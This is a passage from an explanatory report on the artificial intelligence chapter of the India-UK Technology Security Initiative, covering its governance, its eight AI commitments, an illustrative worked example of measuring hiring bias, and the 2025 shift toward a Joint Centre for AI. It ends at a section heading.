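# Artificial intelligence in the India-UK Technology Security Initiative, 2024 to 2026

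## How the initiative began and how it is run

The Technology Security Initiative (TSI) is an agreement between India and the United Kingdom to cooperate on seven technologies: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, biotechnology and health technology, and advanced materials. David Lammy, then the British Foreign Secretary, announced it in New Delhi on 24 July 2024, during a first official visit to India. The commitments themselves came out a day later in a policy paper, the UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024). AI is the fourth of its seven chapters. (Indian officials and some analysts write "Technology and Security Initiative". It is the same agreement.)

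The two prime ministers' senior security officials, the national security advisers (NSAs), are in charge of the initiative. This is rare for India. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Carnegie India, counted only two technology partnerships that India ran through its NSA. The other, with the United States, came first.

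### The steps before 2024

The initiative builds on the India-UK Roadmap 2030, a plan for relations over the rest of the decade that the two governments announced on 4 May 2021. With it they raised their ties to a "comprehensive strategic partnership", as Grevatt (2021) reported for the defence publisher Janes. AI was a small part of the plan. The UK India Business Council's summary for companies, *2030 Roadmap for India-UK future relations*, describes an intention to share knowledge about AI, including its regulation and ethics. It also mentions a declaration on digitalisation between the UK's digital ministry of the time and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which now handles the TSI's AI chapter.

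On 26 April 2023, fifteen months before the TSI, the UK and India signed a research memorandum that came with funding. According to the UK government's *UK and India sign landmark research agreement*, this included £3.3 million from Britain, matched by India, for researchers to build skills in areas such as AI, machine learning and bio-imaging. *UK and India commit to research and innovation collaboration*, published by the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), gives UKRI's total new investment as £16 million, also matched by India. The governments agreed to settle the finances of each programme case by case. The sums were modest, and AI researchers had to share them with other fields.

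In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on the risks of the most advanced AI models. In December India hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that promotes responsible AI. In the 2024 factsheet, the two governments welcome the outcomes of both meetings and commit to making India's 2024 chairmanship of GPAI a success.

### A form from Washington

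The US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) explains why security advisers ended up in charge of the India-UK initiative. Narendra Modi and Joe Biden launched iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025), and the two countries' national security advisers then drove projects in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, telecoms, defence and space. Chaudhuri and colleagues date the launch to January 2023, when India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, went to Washington to meet Sullivan, his American counterpart.

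Doval flew home via London, where he met Tim Barrow, then the British NSA, at the Cabinet Office. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, dropped in. The Week's *British PM Rishi Sunak joins UK-India NSA meeting* (2023) quoted the Indian High Commission calling this a "special gesture". Outlook India's *British PM Rishi Sunak Joins Meeting Between NSA Ajit Doval* quoted more of the High Commission's messages, in which Indian diplomats thanked Sunak for support on trade, defence, and science and technology but did not mention the iCET. The link to the iCET comes from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who report that the British side told the Indian team it found the iCET structure attractive, and that the TSI's administrative structure "in some ways" followed the American one. This is one think tank's account of a private conversation, but it fits the sequence of visits, and Carnegie India's researchers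 were well placed to hear about it because Carnegie India co-hosts an annual technology summit with India's foreign ministry.

The plan was public by the spring of 2024. Barrow held talks with Doval in New Delhi on 9 May, according to Lokmat Times' *NSA Doval, UK counterpart discuss critical tech, global issues during strategic dialogue* (2024). The Indian foreign ministry's spokesperson said that the talks "centred around" the coming initiative, as Eastern Eye's *NSA Barrow holds talks with Indian counterpart Doval* reported. Sunak's Conservatives were still in power then, but Labour won the election of 4 July. Less than three weeks later, Lammy announced the finished agreement as part of what the new government called a "reset with the Global South". The UK government's *Foreign Secretary meets Indian Prime Minister Modi* says the NSAs "spearheaded and agreed" the text after negotiations.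 Given the dates, most of the negotiating must have happened under the Conservatives.

Analysts differ on what the two countries wanted from the initiative. In *Exploring New Frontiers*, a brief from the National University of Singapore a week after the launch, Nachiappan and Tanwar saw China as the "intended and implicit" reason. In their view, the United States and its partners use such agreements to slow China's technology industry and to protect themselves against losing supplies such as semiconductors in a crisis over Taiwan. The factsheet does not mention China, so this is an inference. It fits the chapters on telecoms, minerals and chips well, but it fits the AI chapter less well because most of that chapter concerns research links, governance and bias. Malhotra, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, puts more weight on Britain's search for a role after Brexit, in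 which closer ties with India have been central.

Ten months into the TSI, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that they had "not yet detected" a clear strategic rationale for it, whereas the iCET had rested on a view shared at the top of both governments that the US-India relationship was uniquely important. They saw the TSI as the work of administrators and warned that it could become one more science partnership like those both countries have with many others. They thought it could have a strategic rationale, because Britain is strong in research but weak in manufacturing at scale, and India can offer scale and a market. They expected India's effort to depend on the investment and technology it got back.

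The TSI also differs in substance from the US-India iCET, on which it was modelled. Nachiappan and Tanwar point out that the iCET had a defence component, with commitments to produce military equipment together, and that the TSI has no clear equivalent. The TSI puts more emphasis on global technical standards and the rules of the internet. In February 2025, Modi and the Trump administration replaced the iCET with a structure called TRUST.

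### Who does what

The two countries' National Security Advisers set the priority areas and look for what the factsheet calls "interdependencies" between technologies. Their deputies review progress every six months. Ministries carry out the work in the seven chapters, mostly through channels that already existed.

| Chapter | India | UK | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Department of Telecoms | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue (telecoms pillar) |
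| Critical minerals | Ministry of Mines | Foreign Office; energy department | None specified |
| Semiconductors | MeitY | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue |
| AI | MeitY | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue |
| Quantum | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | Science and innovation dialogue, with a wider scope |
| Biotechnology and health technology | Department of Biotechnology | DSIT | New high-level partnership |
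| Advanced materials | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | New high-level dialogue |

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is involved in six of the seven chapters, while five ministries and departments share them in Delhi. A project that uses AI in telecoms networks, for example, falls to one department in London and two in India. The NSAs are presumably meant to help with this. Chaudhuri and colleagues see the main promise of the structure as giving officials who answer to an NSA a better chance of overcoming the ordinary friction between departments.

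The main channel for AI is the Strategic Tech Dialogue between MeitY and DSIT, which predates the TSI. The governments undertook to "expand the mandate" of this dialogue to carry out the AI chapter. They created no new AI body and set no schedule for the dialogue's meetings. They also planned to discuss global technology governance and digital standards in a "Strategic Tech Policy Dialogue", which looks like the same channel under a slightly different name. Companies had some contact with officials on AI before the launch. techUK, the British technology trade body, mentions in *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative* that it took part in two earlier UK-India working groups on responsible AI.

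A separate mechanism is meant to promote trade in the seven technologies and resolve problems with licences and regulation. India's Ministry of External Affairs leads it with "the UK government", with no British department specified. British academics told Chaudhuri and colleagues that export licensing rules made joint research with Indian universities "extremely onerous", because a university cannot easily get a licence for a technology that is still in development and has no known final use. The iCET had a Strategic Trade Dialogue for such matters, which met in Washington in June 2023 (White House, *Joint Fact Sheet*, 2024). In May 2025 Chaudhuri and colleagues were still recommending that India and the UK build something similar within the TSI. Either the mechanism in the TSI factsheet had not started by then, or it had made too little impression for them to mention it.

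The last part of the initiative's structure is "a channel for industry and academia to help shape the TSI". The governments left its form open, and in practice outside groups have created their own ways to contribute. Carnegie India and King's College London gathered sixty officials, scientists, investors and founders for a closed discussion. In July 2025 techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry published a joint report on the initiative. The recommendations on the techUK (2025) report page include easier export licensing for India and a formal "Track 1.5" dialogue, meaning regular meetings of officials with people from outside government, to hold both sides to account for the report's proposals. Industry would probably not have asked for this dialogue if a working channel had been in place. In June 2026 Nasscom, the Indian IT industry's main association, set up a UK Technology Advisory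 Council. According to IANS's *Nasscom forms Technology Advisory Council to boost India-UK tech partnership* (2026), the council gives structured advice to India's High Commission in London, which makes it a channel to only one of the two governments.

### What kind of document it is

The TSI is a political statement. The factsheet has no clauses on entry into force, disputes or withdrawal, and much of it consists of undertakings to "explore", "support" or "work towards" something. The governments describe the initiative as "a platform and a strong signal of intent". Several organisations wrote at the time that the two countries had "signed" it, which makes it sound firmer than it is. The India-UK trade agreement of 2025, by contrast, is a treaty. It went through the scrutiny procedure of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, and MPs debated it during the scrutiny period (transcript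 in Westminster Brief, *UK-India Free Trade Agreement*). The TSI did not need to go through that procedure, though MPs discussed it on 28 April 2026 in a general debate with no decision attached. Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP who opened the debate, said that the TSI was "not a vague statement of intent" and asked that delivery match the ambition (transcript in Westminster Brief, *UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, 2026).

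The TSI has no AI budget, so any work under its AI chapter had to be paid for from other budgets. The only research money in the British launch announcement was a £7 million call for work on future telecoms. When an MP asked in August 2025 what progress the government had made in unlocking investment through the TSI, the trade minister Chris Bryant called AI a key area but gave the same £7 million for telecoms as his example. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Technology* (2025), contains no figure for AI under the initiative. techUK's launch note had listed "funding" for joint challenges to detect bias in AI, but the factsheet commits the governments to the challenges without attaching any funding. Chaudhuri and colleagues consulted people who wanted stable, long-term money for the TSI, and suggested that existing research funders and foundations find ways to provide it.

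### The half-yearly reviews

A review every six months from July 2024 would have made four by December 2026, but public sources report only one. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, the deputy NSAs met in London at the end of January 2025. That February, *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (Barad, 2025) also reported that the deputies had recently met there to assess the initiative. Neither account gives an agenda, lists decisions or refers to an official record. Chaudhuri and colleagues expected the NSAs to hold their own review in the summer of 2025. No official account of that meeting, or of any deputies' review, seems to be public. The deputies may well have met on schedule, but nobody outside the two governments can check.

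The public has only a few sentences about meetings at a higher level. On 23 April 2026 Doval and Jonathan Powell, Barrow's successor, held their annual Strategic Dialogue in New Delhi. NDTV's *Tech, Terror And Defence* reported that they reviewed the TSI and noted "tangible outcomes" in telecoms, critical minerals and AI. The only project the report describes is a semiconductor plant in Odisha. The Indian foreign ministry's summary, as relayed by News On AIR's *NSA Ajit Doval meets his counterpart from UK, Jonathan Powell* (2026), does not mention the TSI. On 28 April Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT, told the Commons in a single sentence about the talks that the two sides had agreed the next phase "must prioritise business engagement and growth". This is a notable change of emphasis for a security initiative, and no published paper explains it. In June the two foreign ministers expressed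 satisfaction with the TSI's progress at the first annual review of Vision 2035, a later and broader plan for relations, according to News On AIR's *EAM Dr S Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper review progress* (2026).

The United States and Britain have both published more than this about other reviews with India. After the American and Indian national security advisers met in June 2024 under the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), the White House published a joint fact sheet, which recorded that their deputies had held a review in New Delhi the previous December. When the top officials of the British and Indian foreign ministries met in London to review the Roadmap 2030, the UK government's public notice *UK reaffirms 2030 Roadmap commitments at high level dialogue with India* gave the date, participants and subject.

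## What the July 2024 text promises on AI

The AI chapter of the UK government's factsheet has one sentence of aims, eight bullet points and a closing line that assigns the work to MeitY and DSIT. The two governments aim to "work towards safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI" but define none of the four adjectives. They add that such AI can "strengthen interoperability between our AI governance frameworks", though the drafters presumably meant that officials would do this.

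### Interoperability between two countries without an AI law

In engineering, two systems are interoperable if they can work together despite different designs. Applied to AI rules, the word suggests that a company could test and document a product once and use the results in both countries, even where the rules differ. Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research network, launched an international advisory council in October 2025. Its annual report lists "interoperability of frameworks rather than uniformity" among the themes of the council's first meetings (RAi UK, 2025).

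In July 2024 neither country had a general law on AI. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) had confirmed that February that existing British regulators were to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (a way to challenge a decision). The principles had no statutory force. On 17 July, a week before Lammy announced the TSI, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not set out a bill (Euronews, 2024).

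India's IT ministry, MeitY, was issuing advisories to online platforms, which are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. On 1 March 2024 MeitY told platforms that they needed explicit permission before offering "untested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and gave them 15 days to report on what they had done. Experts objected that this would stifle startups. A minister then wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms, and on 15 March MeitY replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels instead of requiring permission. The ministry still threatened prosecution for non-compliance, even though the advisory was not binding. According to Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, the new version also kept a line saying that the use of AI should not allow bias or discrimination.

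In mid-2024, a British company selling software for screening job applications, for example, had to follow data protection law at home, on which the regulator had issued guidance about fairness in AI. In India it might have had to label the software as unreliable and keep it from discriminating. Neither system produced a certificate that the other could have recognised, so the two governments had little to make interoperable. Work on shared definitions, test methods and paperwork would have been useful, but the AI chapter does not mention any of these, or any particular standard.

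There is still a case for starting early, because governments can agree on a test more easily before each has written its own into law. India also had reason to prefer interoperability to copying British rules. In July 2025 RAi UK and partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America published a white paper criticising the direct transfer of AI governance from rich countries to poorer ones.

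### The eight commitments

Some of the eight commitments would produce something an outsider could ask to see, while others would be hard not to meet. The table sorts them by what they would produce.

| Commitment | Governments' wording | Kind | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, GPAI and UN | "work together more closely" | Process | Joint positions, if published |
| Policy exchange on AI applications | "establish a mechanism" | Process | Whether it meets |
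| Trade missions | "facilitate" | Process | Whether delegations travel |
| Bias in AI | "equip", through three activities | Named products | Joint challenges, a platform, a conference |
| Research partnerships | "support" | Intention | Almost any new partnership would count |
| Joint Centre for Responsible AI | "provide" recommendations | Named product, then an aim | The recommendations |
| Knowledge sharing | "explore opportunities" | Intention | Very little |
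| Links between AI centres; expert report | "promote"; "commission" | Intention; named product | The report |

The governments "will ensure" that India's 2024 chairmanship of GPAI, the intergovernmental group on responsible AI, "delivers successful outcomes". "Ensure" is the firmest verb in the chapter, but the promise is one of the vaguest because the governments do not define success. Two members also cannot guarantee success for the whole group. The promise is the only AI commitment with anything like a deadline, since it concerns a particular year.

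The mechanism for policy exchange concerns "applications of AI", which suggests a focus on uses in fields such as health or farming more than on regulation. It has no name or schedule, and may simply be the Strategic Tech Dialogue between MeitY and DSIT, in which case the governments kept the promise as soon as they widened that dialogue's mandate. The closest public event to such an exchange was organised by industry. On 30 January 2026 techUK and a partner body, UKAIBC, held a "UK-India Policy Exchange" roundtable in New Delhi with more than fifty people from government, companies, universities and philanthropy, according to techUK's *India AI Impact Summit Day 4* (2026).

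The line on trade missions refers to "critical technologies with enterprise applications" and does not mention AI, so a delegation of chip designers would qualify. Digital Watch's *UK and India forge strategic tech alliance* reported plans for a November visit to Kolkata by a British trade delegation exploring work on AI and semiconductors. Such missions are easy to count, but it is hard to know which would have happened without the TSI.

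The governments undertake to support new research partnerships "alongside existing joint programmes". They give two examples of existing programmes, the Weather for Climate Science Services Partnership and the UK-India Education Research Initiative, but no examples of new partnerships. The commitment on knowledge sharing is looser still, because the governments undertake only to explore it, and a single conversation would count. It covers uses of AI across fields, the principles and mechanisms of data governance, and "machine learning models", which could mean handing over trained models or holding a seminar about them.

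In the July 2024 text, the two governments promised recommendations for a joint Centre for Responsible AI, not the centre itself. To produce them, the governments would build on work that the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, and the universities of Southampton and Oxford were already completing. The recommendations would then provide "valuable building blocks" for a centre of British and Indian experts from universities and industry. The governments did not describe the existing work, set a date for the recommendations or choose a host for the centre. In the UK government's *India-UK joint statement 9 October 2025* (2025), the two prime ministers nevertheless welcomed the centre's establishment.

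Two of the four institutions did work together that autumn. From 23 to 26 September 2024, RAi UK, whose chief executive is Sarvapali Ramchurn of Southampton, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras held a "sandpit" at Neemrana Fort Palace in India, a residential workshop where researchers from different fields devise projects together and pitch them for support. Participants were given the question of how "diverse demographics in India and the UK" could drive responsible AI (RAi UK, 2024). Two joint projects came out of the workshop. Each side pays for its own researchers' time, expenses and travel, according to RAi UK's *Research sandpits*. RAi UK does not present the workshop as part of the TSI, so it is better evidence of an existing relationship between the universities than of the governments keeping a promise.

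In the last of the eight commitments, the governments promise to promote cooperation between British AI centres, "such as The Alan Turing Institute" (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), and unnamed Indian institutions. They also make a much more definite promise, to commission an expert report on where the two countries should focus their joint work on AI.

The report that the governments promised to commission does not seem to be public. It may still exist, because they did not promise to publish it. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, techUK and UKAIBC released a report on the outcomes of their January roundtable. Its subject is similar, as it covers where British and Indian approaches to AI regulation and governance could work together. But the two organisations were following up their own event, a year and a half after the factsheet, and techUK does not describe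 the report as commissioned by the governments.

### Bias, and what a joint challenge would test

The most detailed commitment concerns bias. The governments want researchers, practitioners, policymakers and people in industry to be able to "detect, mitigate and challenge bias in AI algorithms". They propose joint bias detection challenges, a platform for developing and testing solutions together, and a conference that both countries would host. Both governments had already told regulators or companies to act on bias, which may be why they could agree on this much detail.

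An AI model is biased, as the term is used here, if it makes systematically worse or less favourable decisions for one group of people than for another without good reason. PRS Legislative Research's *Science & Technology Policy Brief*, written for an Indian audience, traces bias to training data and design choices. For example, if most of an employer's past recruits came from group A, the data used to train its shortlisting software will include few successful applications from group B, and the software may score that group's applicants too low. A design choice can also cause bias. If the developer trains the model to predict whom managers hired, when the aim is to find people who do the job well, the model will copy the managers' preferences.

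Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply, and that 500 in each group are suitable for the job. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 450 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 80% |
| Suitable people rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted (rate) | 30% | 10% |

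The model is right 80% of the time for both groups, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong. But it is three times as likely to reject a suitable person from group B as one from group A. Its mistakes mostly help applicants from group A and mostly hurt those from group B.

The factsheet does not specify a format for a detection challenge. One option is for organisers to give each team a model like this one and a set of applications, and ask them to find which groups the model treats worse, by how much and why. In a second round, the teams could try to repair the model. The organisers would then test the repairs on applicants the teams had never seen, because a repair can fit the practice data and fail on new people.

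The organisers would also have to choose a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures conflict. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in group A are suitable but only 200 of 1,000 in group B, and that the model rejects 10% of suitable people and shortlists 10% of unsuitable people in both groups. The model is fair if the measure is error rates. Yet the shortlist from group A has 450 suitable people out of 500, or 90%, while the shortlist from group B has 180 out of 260, or 69%. An employer could fairly complain that shortlisted people from group B are less likely to be suitable. British and Indian officials would have to agree on a measure before a joint challenge could start, and that agreement would have been a small, practical part of the interoperability they wanted.

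The UK could already learn from a grant competition that DSIT launched in 2023 with the innovation agency Innovate UK and support from the data protection and equality regulators. It provided more than £465,000 for new ways to deal with bias, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). DSIT's full findings describe one project on screening CVs and another on a system that warns hospital staff of cardiac arrests. A main lesson was that nobody can detect bias without demographic data, which organisations struggle to get. In the example above, a tester who does not know who belongs to group B cannot calculate the 30%.

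This problem would have been harder and more interesting in a joint challenge, because the relevant groups differ between India and the UK. Speakers at a meeting in New Delhi named caste-based bias as an often overlooked problem, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi*. A British test that recorded only sex and ethnicity would miss this bias, even if the software inferred caste from surnames. The best argument for doing the work together is that a product could pass in Britain and fail in India.

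There is no public trace of a joint bias detection challenge or of the shared platform up to December 2026. The two governments could have commissioned a report quietly, but a challenge needs entrants and a platform needs users, so their absence from public sources is fairly strong evidence that neither started. Officials also had every reason to list their achievements in the anniversary statement of July 2025, but the account of it in Lokmat Times' *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) mentions a UK-India conference on AI and plans for the joint centre, and no challenge, platform or expert report.

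The closest event was a responsible AI hackathon for sixty schoolgirls in Delhi in September 2024, which RAi UK ran with the education organisation Technovation and a local institute. RAi UK's *2024 Builders of Better AI* (2024) says the girls learned to solve real-world problems with AI, which is worthwhile but is not bias detection. Meanwhile, the two countries worked separately. DSIT finished its competition, and IIT Madras launched a tool for evaluating AI and IndiCASA, a dataset for finding bias in language models in the Indian context. A joint platform could naturally have built on this work.

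### What the chapter leaves out, and what "safe" means

The AI chapter commits no money. Britain's International Science Partnerships Fund, one of the backers of the telecoms research programme, could also pay for AI work. In February 2024, DSIT had announced a £9 million partnership with the United States on responsible AI through the fund. The telecoms work later grew into a centre with an initial £24 million over four years from the Indian and UK governments, according to the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre*.

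The text also omits compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The semiconductor chapter covers chip design, manufacturing and supply chains, but not researchers' access to computing power. The British government had committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023, but did not offer India a share of them in the TSI. After consultations in 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that AI needed infrastructure like Stargate, the American data-centre project, and that India and the UK could build something together.

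The governments also left out testing of the most capable models and cooperation between safety institutes. Britain had an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, but India had not yet set one up, so the British institute had no obvious partner. It could still have offered Indian researchers training or a joint exercise, but the factsheet mentions no such offer.

This makes it hard to infer much from the word "safe". In DSIT's February 2024 paper, safety often meant protection against AI-related harms in general. The department sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse, and autonomy, where AI systems act with limited human supervision. Bias is a societal harm, so the bias package counts as safety work in this broad sense. The AI chapter does not directly address misuse or autonomy.

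In the biotechnology chapter, the two governments agree to exchange insights on AI tools for work such as genomics and engineering biology. They refer to ethics, law and responsible innovation. They do not mention misuse, although the chapter was an obvious place to do so and DSIT had warned five months earlier that someone could use a drug-discovery model to make harmful compounds.

In the remaining sentence on AI, both sides "welcome the outcomes" of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. At that summit, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on sharing responsibility for the risks of advanced AI, and leading developers committed to let governments test their most powerful models. By welcoming these outcomes again, India and the UK confirmed that they still supported that agenda, but they did not take on any new task under it.

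## How the promises were restated in 2025, and the Joint Centre for AI

In 2025 the two governments held one conference on AI and published three texts that restated their plans. Over the year, most of the activities in the 2024 factsheet stopped being mentioned. One institution replaced them, the India-UK Joint Centre for AI, which the prime ministers announced on 9 October had been established.

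### The conference in Bengaluru

The first UK-India Conference on AI took place in Bengaluru in February 2025, a few weeks after the deputy national security advisers met in London. It is the only part of the 2024 bias package with a visible result. According to The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative, unveil new plans* (2025), the governments credited the conference with advancing responsible AI. Dan Aldridge, the MP who opened the Commons debate on the TSI in April 2026, called it a conference "on AI opportunities" in the transcript published by Westminster Brief. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither government seems to have published a programme, a list of speakers or any conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there discussed bias.

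Calling the conference the "first" suggested that more would follow, but in October 2025 the prime ministers did not mention a second one, and neither did Kanishka Narayan, the DSIT minister, when he listed the TSI's achievements for MPs the following April.

### Three texts in eleven weeks

Modi was in London on 24 July 2025 to sign the trade agreement, and the UK government published a statement on the TSI's first year the same day. According to The Tribune, the two sides gave figures for telecoms research (£7 million) and the second phase of a critical minerals supply-chain observatory (£1.8 million). For AI, they cited the conference but gave no figure. The plans included the joint centre, which would promote "trusted" AI innovations.

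That day Modi and Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, also endorsed Vision 2035, a ten-year plan for the whole relationship. It made AI one of three priorities within the TSI, where it had previously been one of seven chapters. The plan's summary page, the UK Government's *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025), describes the initiative as focused on telecoms, AI and critical minerals, with the other four technologies left for "future collaboration".

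AI is the second of nine technology items in the full text of the plan, which is on the Indian prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2025). The governments wanted to "boost economic growth" through a joint centre that would promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption". They also planned to create open-source software together, which anyone can use and modify, so that British and Indian businesses could build AI products on it. Other parts of the plan include AI in financial services and joint work on AI for the climate. The governments promised "time bound action" across the plan but set no date for anything in the AI item.

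Starmer travelled to Mumbai in October with 125 business, university and cultural leaders. In the UK Government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025), the two prime ministers "expressed happiness" at the establishment of the AI centre, a telecoms centre and an industry guild for critical minerals. The AI centre would now work on health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology (the design of organisms and biological materials for practical use).

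The table sets the wording on AI side by side. The row for the anniversary statement follows The Tribune's account of it.

| Text | Kind of AI wanted | Name of the centre | Status of the centre | Work on bias or AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factsheet, July 2024 | "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy" | Centre for Responsible AI | Recommendations to come | Bias challenges, testing platform, conference; interoperable governance |
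| Anniversary statement, 24 July 2025 | "trusted" | Joint centre for AI | Planned | The February conference, looking back |
| Vision 2035, 24 July 2025 | "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption" | Joint centre for AI | Planned | None in the AI item |
| Joint statement, 9 October 2025 | "responsible and trustworthy" | Joint Centre for AI | Established | None |

### From governance to adoption?

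"Safe" was the first adjective used for AI in 2024, but it is missing from the AI passages of both Vision 2035 and the October statement. The centre's name also no longer includes "Responsible". The governments may have shifted their main focus from governing AI to getting companies to use it, or drafters may have cut the adjectives to keep the summit texts short.

Brevity is a poor explanation for why the AI item in Vision 2035 dropped earlier vocabulary such as "responsible". The item runs to 53 words, and part of it covers the open-source plan, which was not among the eight commitments of 2024. The telecoms item is slightly shorter, at 47 words, but includes "secure-by-design" networks, cyber resilience and work in two international standards bodies. The October passage on the AI centre is much shorter than the AI item, yet it uses "responsible" again.

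The occasion probably mattered more. The governments released Vision 2035 alongside a trade deal and put growth and jobs at the top of its expected results. In October the prime ministers were reporting on the TSI, and they returned to language closer to that of 2024. The word "safe" also returned. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the centre would enable "the safe adoption of AI", and the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), a press release of 3 December, describes the countries' AI collaboration as "safe and responsible". Dropping an undefined adjective for a few months did not remove any obligation either.

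The promised activities are better evidence, and they changed. The AI passages of Vision 2035 and the October statement omit the bias challenges, the shared testing platform, the expert report and the interoperable rules, and include adoption and software for businesses instead. Some interest in rules survived in two more general passages that don't mention AI. In PMIndia's text of Vision 2035, the governments support "regulatory collaboration" in critical and emerging technologies, and in the defence chapter they mention a partnership under the TSI on developing such technologies securely.

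Not all British politicians noticed the change. In April 2026 Aldridge praised the TSI because its approach to AI "emphasises governance as well as innovation", and called it vital to exchange expertise on safety and bias testing with India. Narayan's reply was mostly about investment, jobs and joint projects, and did not mention bias. The governments did turn towards adoption, but the evidence for this is mainly the promises they stopped making, and the omission of the word "safe" adds very little to it.

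The centre may simply have been renamed to avoid confusion, since IIT Madras already had a Centre for Responsible AI and Britain had Responsible AI UK. Neither government seems to have explained the change. Some outsiders kept using the old name. An August 2025 update to *UK and India Strengthen AI Collaboration Under New Technology Security Initiative* (2024), a post on BABL AI's company blog, still refers to a "joint Centre for Responsible AI".

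### Was the Neemrana workshop part of the plan?

In 2024 the governments promised recommendations for the centre, but nobody seems to have published them. The closest thing to public evidence of preparation is the Neemrana workshop that RAi UK and IIT Madras held in September 2024.

According to RAi UK's brochure, participants spent the first of the four days on cultural and demographic differences between India and the UK, and on four "core" challenges. On the second day they reviewed the hosts' existing research and came up with new project ideas. Teams formed on the third day, took criticism from each other and from mentors, and had until 8.30 that evening to submit a draft presentation. On the last day they pitched to a panel. The mentors included academics from IIT Bombay, IIT Delhi, Nottingham and Swansea.

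The workshop had no session on designing a joint centre or writing recommendations to governments. The organisers wanted research projects and got two. RAi UK's money came from the Technology Missions Fund, a British research fund, and the organisers introduced the event as a partnership between two research centres. A residential event of this size would also have been difficult to plan in the two months after Lammy's announcement. This suggests that the workshop ran alongside the TSI but was not part of it.

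In their article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chaudhuri and colleagues noted that "a fair bit of work" on the TSI had begun before its formal launch. The governments were partly renaming existing links. The Southampton-Madras link was a strong one and would have been an obvious foundation for the joint centre. It may yet turn out to be one, but no public document connects the two.

### What "established" meant

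The Indian government's list of results from Starmer's visit has one line on the centre: "Establishment of the India-UK Joint Centre for AI" (PMIndia, 2025). Some other items on the list are worded carefully. The University of Surrey had only "in-principle approval" for a campus in India, and Lancaster had a letter of intent. By that standard, "establishment" ought to mean that the centre existed.

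But they also used "establishment" for the critical minerals guild, which Modi, speaking in Hindi that day, said the two countries had decided to set up. The word could evidently refer to a decision. Aldridge seems to have understood it this way for the AI centre. More than six months after the announcement, he told MPs that both governments "have agreed to establish" it.

Aldridge also said the Joint Centre for AI was meant to advance AI in telecoms, including telecoms security, but that is the job of the India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre, which the prime ministers announced in the same paragraph. Aldridge had been in India the month before, discussing the TSI with officials from both countries. If an MP that well briefed could confuse the two centres, the AI centre probably had little public profile.

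The connectivity centre is the natural comparison, because it came from the same initiative and the same summit.

| | Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Joint Centre for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Joint notice by DSIT and India's telecoms department, plus the joint statement | A line in the joint statement and one in India's list of results |
| Money | Initial £24 million from the two countries combined | No sum |
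| Duration | Four years | No period |
| Run by | UKRI and India's telecoms department | Nobody named |
| Companies | BT, Ericsson and Nokia | Nobody named |
| Fields | AI for telecoms networks; satellite and airborne networks; telecoms security | Health, climate, financial technology, engineering biology |

The connectivity centre is a funding programme, not a building. According to the UK government's notice, it funds research at "established UK and Indian research centres", shared test facilities, partnerships between universities and companies, and work on technical standards. So the Joint Centre for AI's lack of an address is not a fair reason to doubt it. The more serious gap is that nobody has said who funds or runs it.

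Telecoms had a head start on AI, which had a February conference and a set of unpublished recommendations. The two countries already had a joint telecoms research programme and a partnership between their telecoms laboratories, C-DOT in India and SONIC in Britain. UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India* reports that two UKRI bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, launched the connectivity centre, so organisations used to giving out grants were in charge from the start. Officials also had a reason to hurry, because they expected the technical and commercial shape of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to emerge over the following four years. Ericsson and Nokia, which sell network equipment, and BT, which runs a network, had a direct interest in the research, and the UK government reported that they planned to contribute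 to it.

The best-funded AI research under the TSI is therefore in the telecoms chapter. Using AI to run networks more efficiently is one of the connectivity centre's three research areas. If the governments split the £24 million evenly among the three, about £8 million would go to this work, or £2 million a year. They have not published a split, so this is only a rough estimate.

### The centre since October 2025

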